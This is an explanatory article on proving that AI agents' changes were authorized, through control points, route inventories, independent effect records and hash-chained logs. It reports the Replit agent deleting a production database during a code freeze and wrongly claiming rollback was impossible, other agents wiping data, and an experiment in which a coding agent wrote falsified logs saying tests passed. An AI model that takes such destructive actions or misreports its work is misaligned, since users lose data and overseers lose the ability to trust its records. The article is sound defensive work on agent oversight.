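# Showing that every change made by an AI agent was authorized: complete mediation and reconciliation

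## What it means to show that every change was authorized

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that can act on other systems, for example by deploying software, paying an invoice, deleting a file or sending an email. An organization that uses agents may state that none of them can change anything important without authorization. It can support that statement in two ways. It can design its systems so that every such change has to pass a control point, the component that decides whether a requested change may go ahead. It can also compare a record of what changed with a record of what somebody approved after the changes are made, which bookkeepers call reconciliation. Software developers use reconciliation too, and in November 2003 it revealed an intruder's change to a copy of the Linux source code.

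### The Linux kernel case

At the time, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, kept their master copy in a system called BitKeeper. Some preferred another system, CVS, so BitMover, the company behind BitKeeper, ran a gateway that converted the master copy to CVS and put the result on a public server. On 5 November, BitMover's Larry McVoy told the kernel mailing list that somebody had modified the CVS copy directly.

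McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, pasted the log of the affected file, kernel/exit.c, which had three extra entries, all from the previous day. The earliest added two lines and the next removed 58, both with empty log messages. The last put 58 lines back with the comment "Oops, I worked on the the wrong file, fixed again." All three carried the user name of a developer who swore he had not made them. The entry before them, from 27 October, ended with "(Logical change 1.14141)", a pointer that the gateway added during conversion so that readers could trace an edit to its BitKeeper changeset. The extra entries had no pointer because they had never been through the gateway.

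McVoy found the two added lines through a script that compared BitMover's internal files with the public server's every night and sent mail if they differed, as he explained in an email reprinted in Miller and Barr's *Linux kernel development process thwarts subversion attempt*. He looked at the log only after the script flagged the file. In his first message, he called the matter no big deal. A little over two hours later, after other developers had looked at the lines, he agreed in *Re: BK2CVS problem* that they were a backdoor that would have given its user full control of the machine, and admitted that he had missed it.

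The comparison caught the change before the man who ran the comparison understood what the change did. The method is appealing mainly because it detects code that did not come from the approved source, even if nobody has recognized the code as bad. A reviewer has to recognize bad code, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, told Miller and Barr that two lines in five million do not stick out.

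Every later example has the same parts as this case: a change, an effect record and an authorization record. An effect record shows which changes actually happened, and here it consisted of the files and log on the public server. An authorization record shows who approved which action and for how long, and this case had only something close to one. Each entry in an authorization record is called a grant. Reconciliation compares the two records in both directions and explains every difference. A change for which it finds no covering grant is called an unmatched change.

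*The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, a retrospective on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes the missing tag as a pointer to the record of the change's approval. McVoy described it more modestly, as a way to work out changeset boundaries. A changeset's presence in BitKeeper implied that the developers had accepted it, but an implied approval is weaker evidence than a grant that names the approver and the action.

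The log on the public server was also weak evidence on its own. It contained a false author and a plausible excuse. BitMover could expose the false entry because it kept a second copy on internal machines, which the intruder had not altered. Changes made by an AI agent likewise require an independent record that the agent, the software that runs it and the team under audit cannot write or alter.

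### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The design half of the problem goes back to a US Air Force study, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them might be malicious. Keeping outsiders out would not stop such a user, who would have a valid account. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

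Anderson's panel required the checking mechanism to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

The system must always invoke the mechanism. If some programs run with the check suspended, Anderson wrote, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamperproof and small enough to verify. By that logic, a maintenance script that skips the approval step is part of the control point, though an organization could easily overlook it. The mechanism must be small so that people can verify that it works correctly and that the system always invokes it. Without that evidence, there is no basis for certifying anything.

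The study applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the supervisor itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and penetration testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson also criticized relying on penetration testing for reassurance, because when testers fail to get in, the system's security is still unknown.

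*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation among eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as to normal running. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. If the system remembers the result of an earlier check, it must also update that result when the authority changes, so that an approval stops working once a manager withdraws it.

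For agents, complete mediation usually means the narrower requirement that every consequential change passes through the control point. A consequential change is a change to the world outside the agent that the organization has decided needs authorization, such as a deployment, a payment, a deletion, a permission change or an external message. The requirement is narrower because an organization may not care about every file an agent reads.

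Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why this is so hard to demonstrate. Preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it requires showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. They considered the alternative of reliably recording violations instead of preventing them, and compared it to putting a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but the next person to open the cabinet will see the damage. They thought this approach was rare in computing because breaking into a computer usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage along with the record of it. That objection is strong when the record is kept inside the system under attack, but much weaker when it is kept somewhere the attacker cannot write.

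### Clark and Wilson's model

Unlike the Air Force, businesses worry mostly about whether their data is right. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a model built around that aim, and that October 38 specialists met to critique it. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) collects the results.

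In the Clark-Wilson model, users can access trusted data only by running certified procedures. Each procedure takes the data from one valid state to another, just as double-entry bookkeeping posts both sides of a transaction or neither. Each permission links a user, a procedure and a set of data, so a clerk might be allowed to run the payment procedure on the ledger but not to edit the ledger directly. Different people handle the steps of a sensitive task. In purchasing, for example, one person submits the requisition, another issues the order, a third receives the goods and a fourth authorizes payment. Only a security officer can change permissions, and every procedure writes to a log.

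The model also requires procedures that check whether the data match the real world, which a reference monitor does not do. Even if every clerk ran the right program with the right permission, the inventory may list a hundred crates when the warehouse holds ninety. The workshop compared this check to the confirmation slips that auditors send to the people a transaction affected, so that someone outside the system can confirm it. Because a busy system is rarely in balance at any given instant, participants suggested taking a snapshot, setting the unfinished items aside, and clearing them against the next snapshot.

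The participants judged the model a useful first approximation, neither complete nor fully consistent. One working group doubted that anyone could draw a firm security perimeter around anything but a toy system. Another pointed out that certified procedures protect nothing if someone can alter the data without going through them, so the model needs a trustworthy operating system beneath it. The participants also thought it unreasonable to try to diagram a large bank's network, because people kept extending it without documenting what they had done. Trying to list every route by which an AI agent could make a change now presents a similar problem.

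### What agents add

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as AI models acting on computer systems for human users by calling tools in a loop. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model picks a tool, receives the result and picks again. A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, for example an email tool with an address and a message. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the agent, carries out the tool calls and usually writes the log.

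The harness is a natural place for a control point because the tool calls pass through it, but one call can set off many operations, as when an agent runs a script. *Kairos* (2026) notes that monitors at the tool-call layer capture only the actions an agent declares, and proposes a monitor at the host computer's input and output instead. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that where enforcement happens determines which operations are visible and which effects it can block.

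Agents also tend to have many routes. A route is any path by which an agent could cause a change, such as an API, a command line, a graphical interface, a script or a stored credential. Some routes are hard to police. For example, an agent that works through a web browser issues clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks is nearly useless because the same click can open a menu or delete a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system that therefore checks the browser's web requests.

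An example given for the same browser involves borrowed credentials. A user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The task needs write access to one comment box, but an agent working in the user's logged-in session may be able to do whatever the user can do there. The site's log may well show only the user's name.

Reconciliation is no substitute for a control point that can refuse a change, because an agent can do serious damage before the next comparison runs. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* concerns an allegation against another coding agent, Claude Code, and the numbers in its title work out to about 466 files a second. At that speed, a nightly comparison like BitMover's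 script can show an organization little more than what it has lost.

The logs are probably an auditor's biggest difficulty. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent's actions may leave no record outside its own log, and that the agent being controlled often records its own approvals. The paper's main example is the claim that a person approves every external email. An auditor can test this claim when a mail gateway logs each delivery and a separate authorization server logs each grant. In the paper's scenario, the gateway's log shows a delivered message that no grant on the authorization server covers, just as the source file change in the Linux case had no matching approval.

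### Correctness, coverage and evidence

People who say that their agents are under control may be making any of three claims, and one can easily be true while another is false. The correctness claim is that the control point makes the right decision about each request it receives. The coverage claim is that every consequential change reaches the control point. The evidence claim is that the organization can show that every such change reached it.

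*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) models an agent's run as a sequence of tool calls t₁, t₂, and so on. At step k, the monitor holds the call, computes the state that would result, s′ = Δ(sₖ, tₖ), and applies a policy Π to that state. If Π(s′) = Block, the call does not run; otherwise it runs and s′ becomes the new state. This clearly defines correct handling of each tool call, but it assumes that every change the agent causes comes from a tool call, so the model leaves out changes caused in any other way.

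*Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate for agent frameworks that guarantees four stated properties for every run, provided that every operation with an outside effect waits for the gate's release. The paper addresses the objection that this merely proves that a gate enforcing four properties enforces them. It responds that it meets the condition operationally but does not prove it. In the tests, the gate was the only exit from the agent's network, and the kernel refused a connection from a tool that had not been connected to the gate. This is good support for coverage in the tested setup, but a company with twenty other systems, and credentials scattered across them, would have to build the same support for each.

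A claim of full coverage also needs evidence. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that moves checks on tool calls into the operating system's kernel, claimed that all 123 paths were mediated. A rebuilt test then enumerated the reachable paths and found 59, of which 43 were mediated, and the author withdrew the claim. Even a company whose agents have never gone around the control point may still be unable to show it if the only log is the one the harness wrote. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarizes a result of Zhao and colleagues on this point: if the party under audit is the only one that writes the log, nobody can prove from that log that it is complete.

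To show that every change was authorized, an organization needs evidence of coverage, meaning that every change went through the control point. Whether the control point's policy is wise is a separate question. The organization can argue for coverage in advance by listing every route by which changes can be made and showing that each one leads through the control point. This argument is only as good as the list of routes. The organization can also check coverage afterwards through reconciliation, which starts from the changes that happened, whatever route they took, and checks each one for a matching authorization. A single confirmed unmatched change disproves the claim, while a clean result is only as reliable as the effect record used to produce it.

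The kernel developers had both kinds of support in 2003. The CVS copy was an automatically generated, read-only export, so the backdoor was never in any real source tree, as Torvalds told Miller and Barr. The design also relied on the assumption that only the gateway wrote to the copy. BitMover learned from the nightly comparison that this assumption was false.

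## Finding every route by which an agent can make a change

An organization can draw its coverage argument as a graph. It lists the entry points where an agent can start something, such as a tool, command line, web page, or script, and the sinks where a change becomes durable, such as a database, payment provider, or mail server. It then draws an arrow wherever one component can pass a request to another. If every path from an entry point to a sink runs through a control point, the control points form a cut, meaning that deleting them would leave no path from any entry point to any sink.

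A set of control points C is a cut if every path π from an entry point to a sink shares at least one node with C, that is, V(π) ∩ C ≠ ∅, where V(π) is the set of nodes on π. A short program can check this. It deletes C, starts at each entry point, follows the arrows until it finds no new nodes, and reports any sink it has reached. This takes little time even on a graph with many thousands of arrows, and the hard part is drawing the graph correctly.

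### A database with one old password

Suppose an agent helps run an online shop, and the sink is the shop's orders database. The shop has installed an approval gateway as its control point. The agent has five routes to the database.

| Route | Path to the database | Through the gateway? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | harness → gateway → database | Yes |
| Admin web page | browser → shop application → gateway → database | Yes |
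| Command line | admin command → gateway → database | Yes |
| Scheduled script | script the agent can edit → job scheduler → gateway → database | Yes |
| Old password | file left over from a data migration → database | No |

Without the last row, deleting the gateway would disconnect the agent from the database. But an engineer who moved the data to a new server last year left a file containing the database password in a folder the agent can read. That file gives the agent a route around the gateway, so the claim that no change can avoid the gateway is false even if the agent never opens the file.

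The shop could change the password, or make the database accept connections only from the gateway. It could also move the check into the database. Every route ends there, so the check would cover even routes nobody has thought of. But the database would need a way to recognize an approved write, and anyone with full administrator rights could probably switch the check off.

The agent may also be able to add arrows, meaning new routes, by editing the gateway's rules or creating a database account. Permission changes are therefore sinks too, and need a control point in front of them.

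The shop is more likely to find the old password if it starts at the database and checks which accounts exist, who or what holds their passwords, and which machines can connect. If it works forward from the agent's list of tools instead, it will easily miss the password.

### Zhu and Wang's route inventory

In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) identify the sink for each family of changes and trace back from it to every declared entry point. The record for each route names its interface, entry point, sink, control point, the code that translates a request into a standard form, and the adapter that makes a final check beside the sink. Together the records form a versioned inventory.

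A "surface witness" ties the cut to that version. It contains digests of the graph, the inventory, the translators, the adapters and the cut. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the underlying data change. A verifier recomputes the digests and checks that every path on every listed route crosses the cut. If someone adds a route or alters a translator, the digests no longer match and the old witness is no longer valid.

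The example inventory has 12 families of effects, including deleting a document, sending a message, recording a ledger entry and granting access. An agent can request each through five interfaces: a graphical interface, a command line, an API, a script, and a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. That makes 60 routes. Each route has five nodes of its own and shares the control point with the others, so the graph has 301 nodes and 300 arrows. The validator confirms that each entry point reaches the end of its route in the full graph and no longer does after the control point is removed. Without the first check, a graph with missing arrows would pass.

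Zhu and Wang then introduced 24 faults into the inventory, one at a time, and the validator rejected every faulty version. They deleted five routes, pointed five others at the wrong sink, removed five translators and added five real bypasses around the control point. The other four faults corrupted identifiers and similar bookkeeping.

This is good evidence that the validator works, but it was tested only on faults it could detect. The bypasses were arrows in the graph, so a search for paths was bound to find them. The deleted routes left gaps because the rules require a record for every pairing of family and interface. The validator would miss a sixty-first route that nobody had written down, because its absence would leave no gap.

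Zhu and Wang's theorems assume that the inventory and graph correspond exactly to the deployed system, and they write that "a route absent from both deployment review and inventory is outside the theorem." They also exclude free-form shell commands, because nobody can list in advance everything such a command might do. The guarantee can cover shell access only if the shell offers a restricted set of operations. This is a large exclusion for coding agents, which do much of their work in a shell.

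The paper also reports that 1,732 scenarios, each run on two simulated runtimes, all ended as intended. A partial cut appears to be much less effective. In the same scenarios, a guard on the graphical interface alone gave the right answer in 576 cases (33.3%). One policy shared by all interfaces got 1,440 right, and the remaining 292 needed further checks, such as binding each approval to its route. Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios themselves, so these figures depend on their choice of cases. They have kept the code and traces private, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests.

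For a real deployment, they recommend evidence from both ends of the path: configuration data showing how entry points lead to the control point, and receipts from the sinks. A source code scan can miss routes that a program registers while running. Receipts show what reached a sink, but they cannot rule out other routes to it.

### What researchers found missing in Linux

Linux developers faced the same problem with the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework, which places hooks, calls that check a security policy for permission, throughout the kernel. Because the hooks sit beside the operations they control, they avoid a problem with checks at the system call interface, which may approve one file while the kernel goes on to act on another that somebody has swapped in. But the developers gave up a single point that would have been easy to verify, since every program has to use that interface.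 Placing the hooks by hand took about two years, according to *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2005), which argued that software could do most of the work.

*Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) describes a kernel modified to log sensitive operations and the permission checks that went with them. The researchers assumed that developers had placed most authorization hooks correctly and looked for inconsistencies, such as an operation that followed a check on one path but not on another.

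One gap was in an old 16-bit version of the call that sets a process's groups. Most old calls convert their arguments and pass them to the current version, which had a hook, so they get its check too. This one set the groups directly, without that check. The standard C library offered no function for it, so ordinary programs would not have used it, and a list of the routes in everyday use would have missed it. The researchers also found three errors in the file system's hooks, which have since been fixed.

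In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) analyzed the source code because a log covers only the code that ran, and one of the benchmarks they used exercised about 20% of the kernel. The tool CQUAL attaches labels to the types of variables. Every protected object, such as a file, starts out "unchecked". A hook changes the label to "checked", and the functions that perform sensitive operations accept only checked objects. If an object can reach one of these functions through any chain of calls without passing a hook, CQUAL reports a type error. In effect this is the cut test, with hooks as the control points.

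The tool reported 524 errors in four parts of the kernel. Most were false alarms, many of them in functions that only initialize an object or count references to it. The researchers eliminated about three quarters of the reported errors by marking such functions as safe.

They showed that at least one of the errors was exploitable. When a program asked to lock a file, the kernel checked its permission and then looked the file up again before locking it, so it could check one file and lock another. A list of hooks would have looked complete, because the hook was there. Logs of ordinary programs would probably not have revealed the problem either, because in normal use both lookups find the same file. The researchers posted a patch, and later kernels included it.

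Some operations began inside the kernel, with no request from a program. For example, when a program crashes, the kernel may save the program's memory to a file. The kernel checked permission when it created that file but not on each later write, whereas it checked every write that a program requested. An organization's scheduled jobs, automatic retries and failover procedures can similarly change important things without anyone making a request that the control point could check.

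Even these studies started from a list of certain kernel data types and assumed that everything sensitive is reached through them. Zhang and colleagues left the possibility of bypassing those types as a separate problem. The researchers had the complete source code of a single program, which is far more than most organizations have for the systems their agents can reach.

### A published list of bypasses

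Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a group of machines, has an official list of routes around its own control point. Its API server is the main way in. The server applies admission control, which is a set of rules about what may run, and writes an audit log. *Kubernetes API Server Bypass Risks*, a page in the official Kubernetes documentation, describes four other ways to change what a cluster runs:

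- through definitions that a machine loads from its own files or a web address
- through the management program on each machine
- through the datastore behind the API server
- through the software that starts containers

Direct requests to the management program or the datastore bypass both admission control and the audit log, so an auditor who relied on the API server's log would find no sign of changes made that way. If a definition loaded by the machine itself fails admission control, the machine still runs it, but the definition does not appear in the API server.

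An inventory built from the names of permissions would get some items on the list wrong. One "get" permission sounds read-only but is enough to run commands inside containers. Certificates issued only for checking the datastore's health often give full read and write access to it.

The page gives mitigations for each route, mostly limits on who can reach particular files, ports and certificates. It is a good starting inventory, but it covers only the standard product, so each organization has to add the routes its own staff have created.

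### Isolating the agent

An organization cannot prove from an inventory that it has found every route, so it may do better to remove every means an agent has of acting and then give back one channel. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes such a design. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, under agreed limits such as a spending budget. With each tool call, it must supply a mathematical proof that the call respects those limits. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct.

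The main theorem is that the limits hold from the start of the contract until it closes, for every agent and every sequence of requests, even if the agent is hostile or is following instructions hidden in an email. The theorem needs several assumptions about the tools and the Airlock. It also assumes isolation, which means that the agent can act on the system only through the calls that the Airlock runs for it. "Agent" includes the model, the code that drives it and any process they start. Nothing else the agent does, whether through files, network connections or shared memory, may change the outside world, the contract's records or a running tool. Each tool receives only the input fixed at the start of the call.

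The argument compares a tool running with the agent present to the same tool running on the same input with all the agent's processes stopped. Under isolation, the agent can influence the tool only through that input, so if input i can take the system from state s to state s′ with agent α present, it can also do so with no agent running. In the paper's notation, this is E^α(i, s, s′) ⇒ E^•(i, s, s′). Engineers can therefore check each tool once, without any agent, and the result holds for all agents. An auditor would not have to revisit this part of the argument when the organization switched to a new model.

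The paper also describes what goes wrong without isolation. Suppose the budget is 2,000 euros and the Airlock's ledger shows 1,500 committed. If the agent also holds a payment credential and spends 800 euros directly, the real total is 2,300. If the ledger doesn't record that payment, it still shows 1,500, and every proof based on it is still formally correct, but the ledger no longer matches the account. If the payment is recorded, the ledger shows a breach, which means the description of what could happen during a tool call was incomplete. Engineers could expand that description to include any payment the agent might make on its own, but then no call could be proved safe and the Airlock would refuse them all.

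Isolation is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. An agent may keep some direct access if the tool descriptions cover everything it could do with that access and the limits would still hold. Isolation also does not restrict other people or services that can reach the same account.

Zhu and Wang must assume that their list matches the deployed system, while Ciliberto and colleagues must assume that their sandbox has no other exit. The sandbox assumption is probably easier to check, because an engineer can examine one boundary instead of every system beyond it. It still needs checking. For instance, Ciliberto and colleagues allow the sandbox a network connection to the model provider, and that connection belongs in the graph.

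### Credentials and outgoing connections

In the shop example, the agent can use the old password only if it can read the password and connect to the database. The shop can close the route by removing either ability. Keeping credentials away from the agent is called credential isolation, and restricting its outgoing connections is called limiting egress. The sandbox that Ciliberto and colleagues describe does both.

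Agents often have more access than they need. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) describes, as examples, a calendar integration with administrator rights over a whole workspace and a database reader that can also write. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock points out that credentials made for long-running software outlive an agent's short task and remain in memory, logs and settings. He proposes issuing each task its own credential, which expires when the task ends. Using the credential requires a second key, which the harness holds and the model never receives, so a copied credential is useless by itself.

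This leaves connections that need no credential, or that use one nobody knew about. Silverlock argues that checking every tool call achieves nothing if the agent can still connect to anywhere on the internet. Network limits also apply to programs that the agent starts, which a check on tool calls may miss. However, network equipment can usually identify a connection's destination but not its purpose. It can block the database's address entirely, but if it allows the address, it generally cannot distinguish a read from a deletion. The harness can, for the calls it handles.

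Silverlock therefore wants both layers, built so that a fault in one does not disable the other. The two still depend on the same policy system, which must refuse requests when it fails. He accepts that the design cannot prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, or through a path that neither layer covers.

### Why an instruction is not a control point

On 18 July 2025 Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software companies, posted that the Replit coding agent he was using to build an application had deleted the entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the database was live. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), the agent's replies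 acknowledged an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. His posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* show that he later found the rollback did work. The agent's explanations of its own behavior, including the widely quoted one that it had "panicked", are probably about as unreliable as that claim.

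Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating customers' development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reported that Replit also planned to enforce code freezes on the agent.

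The code freeze and the instruction to show changes first were text given to a model, and neither removed an arrow from the graph. The agent had the same path to the production database during the freeze as before it. Separating the databases removes that path. Instructions are still useful because they make an agent less likely to try something harmful, but a coverage claim has to hold even when the agent tries it. As Silverlock puts it, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." An auditor should therefore draw the graph as if the agent had no instructions.

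### Why inventories go out of date

A correct inventory can become wrong without anyone editing it, most obviously when someone adds a new tool. Zhu and Wang require a new enrollment whenever a command, endpoint, script, tool or sink changes, and they accept a newly discovered route only under a new version of the inventory. This rule works if somebody reports the change, but a developer who connects an agent to a new service may not think of that as a change to the inventory.

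Permissions tend to accumulate because people notice a missing permission immediately but may never notice an unnecessary one. Silverlock suggests reviewing which permissions agents used and proposing to withdraw those that many successful runs never needed. A person should decide, because an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency.

Default settings are easier to overlook. The Kubernetes management program on each machine accepts anonymous requests by default. Most providers change this, but a team that moves from such a provider to its own installation could reopen a route that its inventory lists as closed. Knowledge of old routes also changes. For example, the Kubernetes documentation has carried a stronger warning about the misleading "get" permission since January 2026.

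The Linux researchers also had to deal with changes to the code. Edwards and colleagues warned that even a trivial edit to the source could disable a hook if programmers could not easily tell which operations it protected. Jaeger was still working on the problem in 2016, when he co-wrote *Maintaining Authorization Hook Placements Across Program Versions*, a paper listed by Researchr. The best answer from the early work was to make the check quick and easy enough to repeat. When Zhang and colleagues moved to a newer kernel, they needed only a few small changes before rerunning their tools. On a 667 MHz computer, the three kernel builds took about half an hour and the CQUAL analysis about ten minutes.

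An organization can do much the same by generating its graph from current account lists, firewall rules and tool registrations, and rerunning the cut test whenever one of them changes. This would catch many new routes, but not one opened by a password that somebody has copied into a file. The organization may discover that copy only after someone uses it to make a change that has no matching approval.

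## Recording changes outside the agent's control

If somebody uses the old password in the shop example, the change goes straight to the orders database and the gateway doesn't log it. The shop can detect the change only with an effect record written somewhere the change leaves a trace. Organizations mostly write such records in four places: the target system (where the change takes effect, here the database), a gateway, the operating system of the agent's machine, and periodic copies of the data.

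### Four places to write an effect record

The target system's own audit log is usually the best place to start, because every change reaches that system, whatever route it takes. The database log could show the old account logging in and the rows it changed. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a working draft for an internet standards body, says services should log each request as they observed it at their boundary, not as the agent reported it. An agent might report changing one order when its request changed forty.

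A gateway can log the whole request and reply within milliseconds, but only for traffic that passes through it. If the connection drops after the gateway forwards a request, its log may not show whether the change went through. Privacy rules can also limit the detail it records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that stores only a digest of a tool call's parameters. If somebody else had kept the original request, an auditor could use the digest to confirm a payment's amount, but could not read the amount from the log.

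The operating system can record which processes ran, which files they changed and which connections they opened. If the agent used the old password, this record would show a program on the agent's machine connecting to the database, but probably not which orders the program changed.

Comparing periodic copies of the data shows what changed between them, however the change was made. BitMover's nightly comparison worked this way, as does much infrastructure drift detection. The comparison does not show who made a change, and it misses any change reversed before the next copy.

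| Place | Who writes it | Detail | Delay | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target system's audit log | The service or its provider | Account, action and often the object changed | Minutes to a day | Event types the service fails to log; changes made beneath the logging layer |
| Gateway | Whoever runs the gateway | Full request and reply, unless reduced to digests | Milliseconds | Every route around the gateway; requests with an unknown outcome |
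| Operating system | A recorder on the machine | Processes, files, connections and exit codes | Seconds | What a remote service did with a request; machines with no working recorder |
| Periodic copy of state | A separate job that reads the system | Values before and after | Up to the full interval | Author, exact time, reversed changes, and effects that leave nothing to copy, such as a phone call |

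Where these records are kept does not by itself make them independent. If the team that runs the shop's agent also administers the database, it can switch off the database's audit log. Sharif argues that a separate recording component has no incentive to omit anything, but if the team under audit runs that component, such as a gateway, the team's incentives may affect what gets recorded. The shop should therefore send the entries to a store that other people administer, using an account that can add entries but cannot change or delete them.

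The target system's log can also have gaps when nobody has interfered with it. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of Microsoft's product for building AI agents. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative actions that the product logs. In August 2025 the researchers created an agent, changed its settings and looked for the matching log entries. After 24 hours they had found only two related events. The log missed four kinds of action: changing an agent's authentication, changing its conversation logging, sharing it and publishing it.

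Microsoft rated the problem as important and fixed all four by early October. In November, two of them again failed to appear consistently, and in March 2026 Microsoft told Datadog that it could not reproduce the fault. Several of these actions are permission changes, which most organizations would surely consider consequential. An auditor who compared that log with a list of approvals could have matched every entry and still missed the actions that were not logged.

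### How a hash chain works

The organization needs to know that nobody has altered a log entry since it was recorded. The usual way to check is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digest of the entry before it. Suppose the shop's log has three entries. The digests below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Stored digest of the previous entry | Digest of this whole entry |
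|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, session starts | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:04, agent refunds €40 on order 1182 | 7c1e | b2a9 |
| 3 | 09:10, session ends | b2a9 | 51f0 |

In Sharif's format, the recorder puts each entry into a standard form, applies the hash function SHA-256 to it and stores the resulting digest in the next entry. The standard form ensures that the order of an entry's fields does not affect its digest. If eₙ is entry n, C(eₙ) is its standard form and pₙ is the digest stored in it, then p₁ is empty and pₙ = SHA-256(C(eₙ₋₁)) for n > 1.

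To check the log, an auditor computes the digest of entry 1 and compares it with the value stored in entry 2, then does the same for entries 2 and 3. If somebody changed the refund to €400, the digest of entry 2 is no longer b2a9 and does not match the value in entry 3. Removing entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 still holds b2a9 but now follows entry 1, whose digest is 7c1e.

A person who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every later digest, so the altered chain still verifies. The shop can detect this by keeping the latest digest, 51f0, somewhere that person cannot change it, or by having a public timestamping service sign it. Any change to the three entries would then produce a final digest that differs from the saved one.

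Signatures add evidence of who wrote an entry. The recorder computes a digest of the entry and signs the digest with a private key, and the auditor checks the signature with the matching public key. Only someone with the private key, which includes the recorder, can alter the entry and produce a valid new signature.

Laws that give people a right to have their data erased complicate the check. When data must be erased, Sharif's format replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original digest, and verifiers accept the break in the chain at that point. The chain still shows that an entry existed, but nobody can read what it contained. An auditor should probably ask for the erasure request behind each tombstone.

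### An intact log can still be incomplete

Suppose the agent also deleted order 1190 at 09:07, but the recorder did not log the deletion. Entry 3 still follows entry 2 and still holds b2a9. All the digests match, the signatures are valid, and the saved final digest is still 51f0. The log is identical to one from a session in which the deletion never happened.

The log has integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries since the recorder wrote them. It is not complete, meaning that some events of the stated kind are missing. A hash chain can reveal that an entry was removed, but not that an event was never recorded, because the chain covers only recorded entries. Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this limit for logs written only by the party under audit.

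In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) grade a record's integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale is useful for comparing products, but even a signed log can be missing half of what happened. They measure coverage separately, and note that this measure alone cannot distinguish a step that did not occur from one that nobody recorded.

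### The Hearsay study

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of checking a harness's log: a seal the harness computes itself, a careful reader, and a second record kept outside the harness. The title comes from the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove that conduct.

A language model read the source code of 16 existing agent frameworks to check what records they keep, and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. None of the 16 kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had only an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit.

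This finding comes only from models reading code, because the human re-check covered other properties. The audit could not cover products without public source code, such as Claude Code. It examined the frameworks as released, and a company using one may have added its own outside record.

The researchers then gave the coding agent aider a hash chain over its own log and made it write false logs. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model had not written, reporting that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

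#### What readers noticed

The second test used five harnesses on 14 programming tasks. The researchers copied 115 of the resulting logs and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. Models and human readers then judged one log at a time. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each flagged 49% of the altered copies, but Claude flagged 5% of the originals and DeepSeek flagged 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, largely because it flagged logs readily, including 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three per log, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

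Clumsier alterations would probably be easier to spot. The researchers had revised theirs through five rounds, until a strong model that saw both copies side by side could not reliably pick out the altered one. (A different company's model later did slightly better than chance, at 61%.)

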